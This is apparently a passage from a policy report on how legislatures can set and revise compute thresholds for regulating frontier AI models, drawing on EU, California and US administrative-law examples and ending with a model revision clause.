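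| Measure | If governments may soon lose the ability to restrain AI | If nobody yet knows what rules AI needs | If AI spreads gradually and harms appear early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, audits and whistleblower protection | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Government experts who can test models | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Stronger defences against cyberattacks and other misuse | Useful but perhaps too slow | Useful | Essential |
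| Protecting model weights from theft | Essential | Useful | Less useful, because similar models soon become widely available |
| Tracking AI chips | Essential | Useful if cheap | Little use |
| An immediate halt to frontier training | Possibly worth the cost | Probably premature | Harmful |
| A fixed compute threshold without review | Fails quickly | Fails if progress is fast | Works only if methods also improve slowly |

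The first two measures are good choices under any forecast, but part of their appeal is that they restrict very little. An audit can show that a company's safeguards are inadequate without giving anyone the power to stop the company. Even if legislators agree on audits, they still have to choose a criterion for which developers to audit.

When a rule takes effect also matters. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, which is early enough if full automation arrives in 2040 but too late if superintelligence arrives in 2027. Bringing such measures forward is much less burdensome than halting research, and is worth doing even if a legislator thinks Erdil is probably right.

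## Writing in the means to revise the criterion

Any criterion a legislature adopts now will probably need changing within a few years. Many laws promise a review for this reason, but these promises have a poor record in the United States. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that routinely update old rules as knowledge improves. They found only five among the 32 reported initiatives they collected, which were mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation.

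### Promised reviews and real ones

A programme qualified as planned adaptation only if it had committed in advance to re-examining the rule and systematically gathered new evidence for that review. In six of the rejected initiatives, agencies had promised a review every two, three or five years, but McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any had happened. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton had each told agencies to re-examine existing rules, but only Bush's order left a public record of results.

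Some agencies either gathered evidence or revised their rules, but didn't do both. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but the staff whom McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The survey can't show how common planned adaptation is, because it drew its cases by asking lawyers and officials for likely examples. The share among all American rules is probably much lower than five in 32.

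The most developed of the five programmes covers air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for six common pollutants every five years. Agency staff summarise the latest science, an outside committee checks the summary, and other officials decide whether to change the standard. The agency has often missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after somebody sued. But the reviews have led the agency to tighten some standards and relax others.

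The reviews also changed what the agency measured for airborne particles. It first limited all suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles to more harm. A compute threshold may need the same kind of change, because a new number won't help if training compute no longer indicates how dangerous a model is.

Congress imposed these reviews on the agency. McCray and colleagues found that no agency had enthusiastically promoted self-correction, and some of the reasons are legitimate. It is hard to enforce a rule that may soon change, a reversal looks like weakness, and re-examining old rules takes money from writing new ones. A legislature that wants reviews therefore has to order them, pay for them and let outsiders sue when they don't happen.

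### Six ways to revise a criterion

| Device | Who acts | How long it takes | What can block it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | An agency or expert panel | Months for the review, longer for any amendment | No budget, or no duty to act on the findings | Developers time projects around the review |
| Agency power to change a number | A regulator | At least three months after adoption in the EU, months to years in the US | Lawsuits, political objections or reluctance | Companies or politicians press for a weaker number |
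| Automatic indexing | Nobody, once the formula is law | Immediate | Missing or secret data | A leading developer moves the line by what it discloses |
| Expiry date | The legislature | Fixed in advance | Deadlock, which ends the rule | Opponents win by delaying |
| Replaceable technical standard | A standards body | Often years | Disagreement or a shortage of experts | Industry writes its own test |
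| Emergency power | A regulator or governor | Days or weeks | A court that sees no emergency | Officials avoid public comment and leave the measure in place |

In a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare periodic review, indexing to the largest training runs, and continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Developers could influence all three by choosing what to disclose and when. Erben, Negele and colleagues favour continuous assessment because permanent staff build up expertise and can respond to a breakthrough at once. But they give too little weight to the fact that everyone can see when an agency misses a fixed date, whereas a body that assesses continuously can put off a decision indefinitely.

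An index can work without rivals' secret compute totals. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 also covered any model that should perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording would have kept pace with better algorithms, but somebody would still have had to judge which models performed that well. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes another self-adjusting approach, taken from chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals already made in the United States and treats any other chemical as new. An AI regulator could similarly keep a list of models it understands and apply extra duties to the rest. It would need a rule for removing a model from the list when somebody discovers a new danger in it.

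Expiry dates force a decision, but they also give opponents of a law an easy way to end it. The 1994 US ban on certain assault weapons lapsed after ten years because Congress did not renew it. It is safer to let only the number in the criterion expire and keep the duties, provided the law specifies which number applies next.

Technical standards can take years to write, although in theory they are easy to replace. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. A law that relies on an outside standard therefore needs a basic test of its own until the standard is ready.

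Emergency powers are the fastest way to revise a criterion. The US Bureau of Industry and Security used one in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip sales to China. An emergency change should lapse after a few months unless the agency confirms it through the ordinary procedure. Without that limit, emergency powers will become the normal way to make rules.

### The dispute over the EU's threshold

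The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, a measure that amends part of a law without a new legislative process. The Commission consults national experts before adopting the delegated act, and the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to use this power "when necessary" so that the threshold reflects the state of the art. The law sets no date for a change and leaves the Commission to judge when one is necessary.

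Other parts of the Act are stricter. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year (European Commission, 2025). The 2026 amendments, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, give it until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product safety law.

In February 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) relayed press reports that the Commission had tentatively planned to revise the threshold that year. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission appears not to have changed it since. Even a delegated act adopted in December 2026 could not take effect before March 2027 under the normal procedure.

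The EU amended the AI Act by full legislation in less than eight months, so slow procedure doesn't explain the delay. The amendment was proposed on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, 2026), and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules but left the compute threshold unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time.

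A better explanation may be that an update could either raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, so they suggested raising it as training runs grew. They assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving, and warned that the threshold might have to be lowered if that reversed.

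Anthropic's December disclosure about its training compute suggests that it may have reversed, at least for one leading developer. Article 51 doesn't settle the matter. Of its two examples of developments that could justify a change, algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

The Commission could reasonably wait if it did not know whether to raise or lower the threshold, but the Act doesn't require it to explain the delay. An annual duty either to change the threshold or to publish reasons for keeping it would have exposed the disagreement. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, and it has said that it could add further thresholds as well as change the existing one. These powers make an outdated threshold less harmful in Europe than in California, though Simmons & Simmons reported that the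 Commission did not expect to refine its qualitative criteria for designation in 2026.

### The power California gave up

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 let California's Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power before they passed the bill. The law requires the Department of Technology to reassess the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to recommend to the legislature how to change them. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check that it applies.

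These are sensible instructions, but McCray and colleagues would call the result learning without changing. California statutes normally take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so if legislators acted on the first recommendation during 2027, the new definition would apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, the threshold would be out of date by another factor of ten by then. The legislature may act without the recommendation, since AB 1 already proposes a threshold of 10^25.

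The vetoed SB 1047 would have delegated more, by having a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. The original threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in force until the agency acted. This default would have prevented a gap in the law, but it would also have let an agency under pressure from industry keep an outdated threshold by doing nothing.

Under the bill, a newly trained model was covered only if it exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change the cost figure. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If computation per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, that cost falls below $100 million in about ten months. After that, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold without covering any more models. Drafters who let an agency revise one part of a test should check that a fixed part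 won't cancel the revision.

### American limits on agency discretion

A US federal agency that wants to change a regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and publish a final rule, which takes effect 30 to 60 days later. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. A White House office also reviews rules with large economic effects, which typically adds several months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", and Congress can shorten the process or set a deadline.

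Agencies also have less freedom to interpret statutes than they used to. Under a doctrine called Chevron deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's arguments may persuade them.

In 2010, the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable. Today a court would ask which side had the better reading of the statute, and the department would have a weaker case. A regulator that set a numerical threshold for "frontier model" without clear permission from Congress would be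 in the same position.

Congress can avoid much of this risk by expressly telling an agency to define the term. But permission to update a compute figure may not let the agency switch to a capability test, even if compute stops being a useful measure. The statute should therefore expressly allow the agency to replace the measure as well as the number.

Very broad permission to revise the criterion can expose a statute to legal challenge. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, and in June 2025 it kept the lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The major questions doctrine is a more practical concern. It requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance, which a licensing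 system for frontier models could well be. A statute is more likely to survive a challenge if it states the danger, lists the evidence the agency must consider and limits the duties the agency can attach to a new definition.

These doctrines limit federal agencies. State agencies work under their states' constitutions and administrative law, so *Loper Bright* did not require California to drop the Attorney General's power.

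### The evidence a revision needs

A scheduled review gives researchers and their funders a reason to study a question that the government would otherwise treat as closed, and to collect the evidence in time for the review. Before the reviews of the particle standard, Congress added money for research into the health effects of particles, and an independent scientific body advised on how to spend it.

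Illinois's audits could supply some of this evidence from 2028, but an audit that only checks whether a company followed its own safety plan would do little to help a regulator revise a criterion. The regulator also needs figures it can compare across companies, such as each model's training compute and its results on a shared set of dangerous-capability tests. These figures should cover models just below the threshold, since those models could show that it is too high. If each auditor chooses different tests, even excellent audits won't give the regulator an overall view of the industry. The regulator should also receive the full audit, because a company can remove the most useful evidence from a public version, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

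Evaluators need access to unreleased models, which California's AB 1 would provide by placing assessors inside companies. In Europe, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their developers since 2 August 2026. But officials must know about an incident before they can ask about it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

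Drug safety reporting shows why voluntary incident data can be incomplete. To report a bad reaction to a new drug, an American doctor had to suspect the drug, then doubt the decision to prescribe it, then find time to send a report. McCray and colleagues therefore judged the old reporting system weak. AI developers have similar reasons not to look too closely at their own models, so a regulator should treat a lack of reports as a reason to check the reporting system.

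Regulators also need enough staff to read all this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect. If assessing a model took one person four months, the unit could assess 108 models a year, provided its staff had no other work. If it had 15 models to assess in a year, it could spend more than two years of staff time on each.

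All five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified separate the people who gather evidence from those who change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but can't rewrite aviation rules. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. By 2010 the board had issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had adopted more than 80 percent of them. An AI safety institute could likewise gather the evidence, while a separate regulator decides whether to change the threshold.

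### Signs that a criterion is failing

A regulator can watch for the signs below between scheduled reviews. They work best if the law names them in advance. The figures are illustrative.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The rule covers more models than staff can assess in a year | Test a sample of the weakest. Raise the line if they are harmless, and otherwise hire staff or simplify the first assessment |
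| A model outside the rule matches covered models on a dangerous-capability test | Designate that model at once, then lower the line or change the measure |
| Leading models score above 90 percent on the test, or its questions have been public for a year | Presume that those models have the ability and commission a harder test |
| Several developers report compute within 20 percent below the line | Check their records, then test the models |
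| Journalists or victims reveal incidents that nobody reported | Widen the definition of an incident and check how developers look for them |

If the rule covers 200 mostly harmless models and misses three dangerous ones, the two errors seem to call for opposite responses, and no new number will correct both. The regulator then needs a different measure, as the Environmental Protection Agency did when it needed to measure smaller particles.

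### Stability and flexibility

Companies need notice of threshold changes because they plan training runs well ahead and a run typically takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds, so that developers know roughly what threshold will apply when a model is finished. They would also set a minimum period between ordinary changes. The FDA's change plans for medical devices apply a similar idea to products.

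Applying a stricter threshold to every model released more than 90 days after the change is announced gives developers notice without creating a long-lived exempt group. If the threshold applied only to training runs that start after the change, developers could rush to start runs before the deadline, and a model might stay exempt for years. Courts also need to know which threshold applied on a given day, particularly before they uphold a fine. The regulator should therefore publish every change with its effective date, and other laws should refer to the threshold "as amended" instead of copying the number.

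Making a rule easier to revise can strengthen or weaken it. President Biden's 2023 order required the Department of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, but President Trump ended that arrangement by revoking the order. McCray and colleagues suspect that public-interest groups are wary of regular reviews because companies have more resources to reargue the same issues each time. Companies may also dislike reviews, since a poor rule that stays the same can disrupt their plans less than a better one that keeps changing.

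The regulator should have to obtain independent test results before loosening the rule. This is better than a ban on ever loosening it, which would prevent some abuse but leave harmless models covered as training runs grow. The regulator should be able to tighten the rule on weaker evidence if the added duty is light and easy to reverse, such as filing test results, but should need stronger evidence to add heavier duties.

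### A model clause

The most important choice in a revision clause is what happens if nobody acts. Keeping the old threshold rewards delay, and letting the law lapse rewards it more. Under the clause below, the threshold falls to a third of its value if the agency misses a decision, which matches the lowest published estimate of yearly algorithmic progress. One missed decision would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^24, about the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Newly covered companies would then have a reason to press the agency for a decision.

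An agency that wanted a stricter rule could exploit this default by staying silent, so developers have very light duties for models covered only because of it. The default will also be too slow to keep up if the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year. But the legislature can write the default without delegating anything, and it doesn't depend on an official's willingness to act. The numbers are starting points for debate.

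1. This law applies to general-purpose AI models that could substantially help someone cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, or could cause such harm without human direction. The agency must follow this purpose whenever it acts under the paragraphs below.
2. A model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The agency may also designate a model below that figure if tests show that it has the abilities described in paragraph 1.
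3. The agency may raise or lower the figure, or replace training compute with another measure, if evidence shows that the change would better identify the models described in paragraph 1. Any new measure must come with its own default for paragraph 6.
4. An independent panel must publish a report on the measure every year. It must also report within 60 days if a model outside the law matches a covered model on a dangerous-capability test, or if the law covers more models than the agency can assess in a year. Developers must give the panel the records and model access it needs.
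5. Within 90 days of each report, the agency must change the measure or publish its reasons for keeping it. If it does neither, anyone the law affects may ask a court to order a decision.
6. If the agency misses that deadline, the figure falls to one third of its previous value until the agency decides. This can happen only once in any 12 months. Developers of models covered only because of this paragraph need only file their training compute and the results of standard tests.
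7. A stricter measure set by the agency applies to models released at least 90 days after the agency publishes it. The agency may loosen the measure only after the panel has published test results that support the change. In an emergency the agency may tighten the measure immediately, for no more than 180 days.
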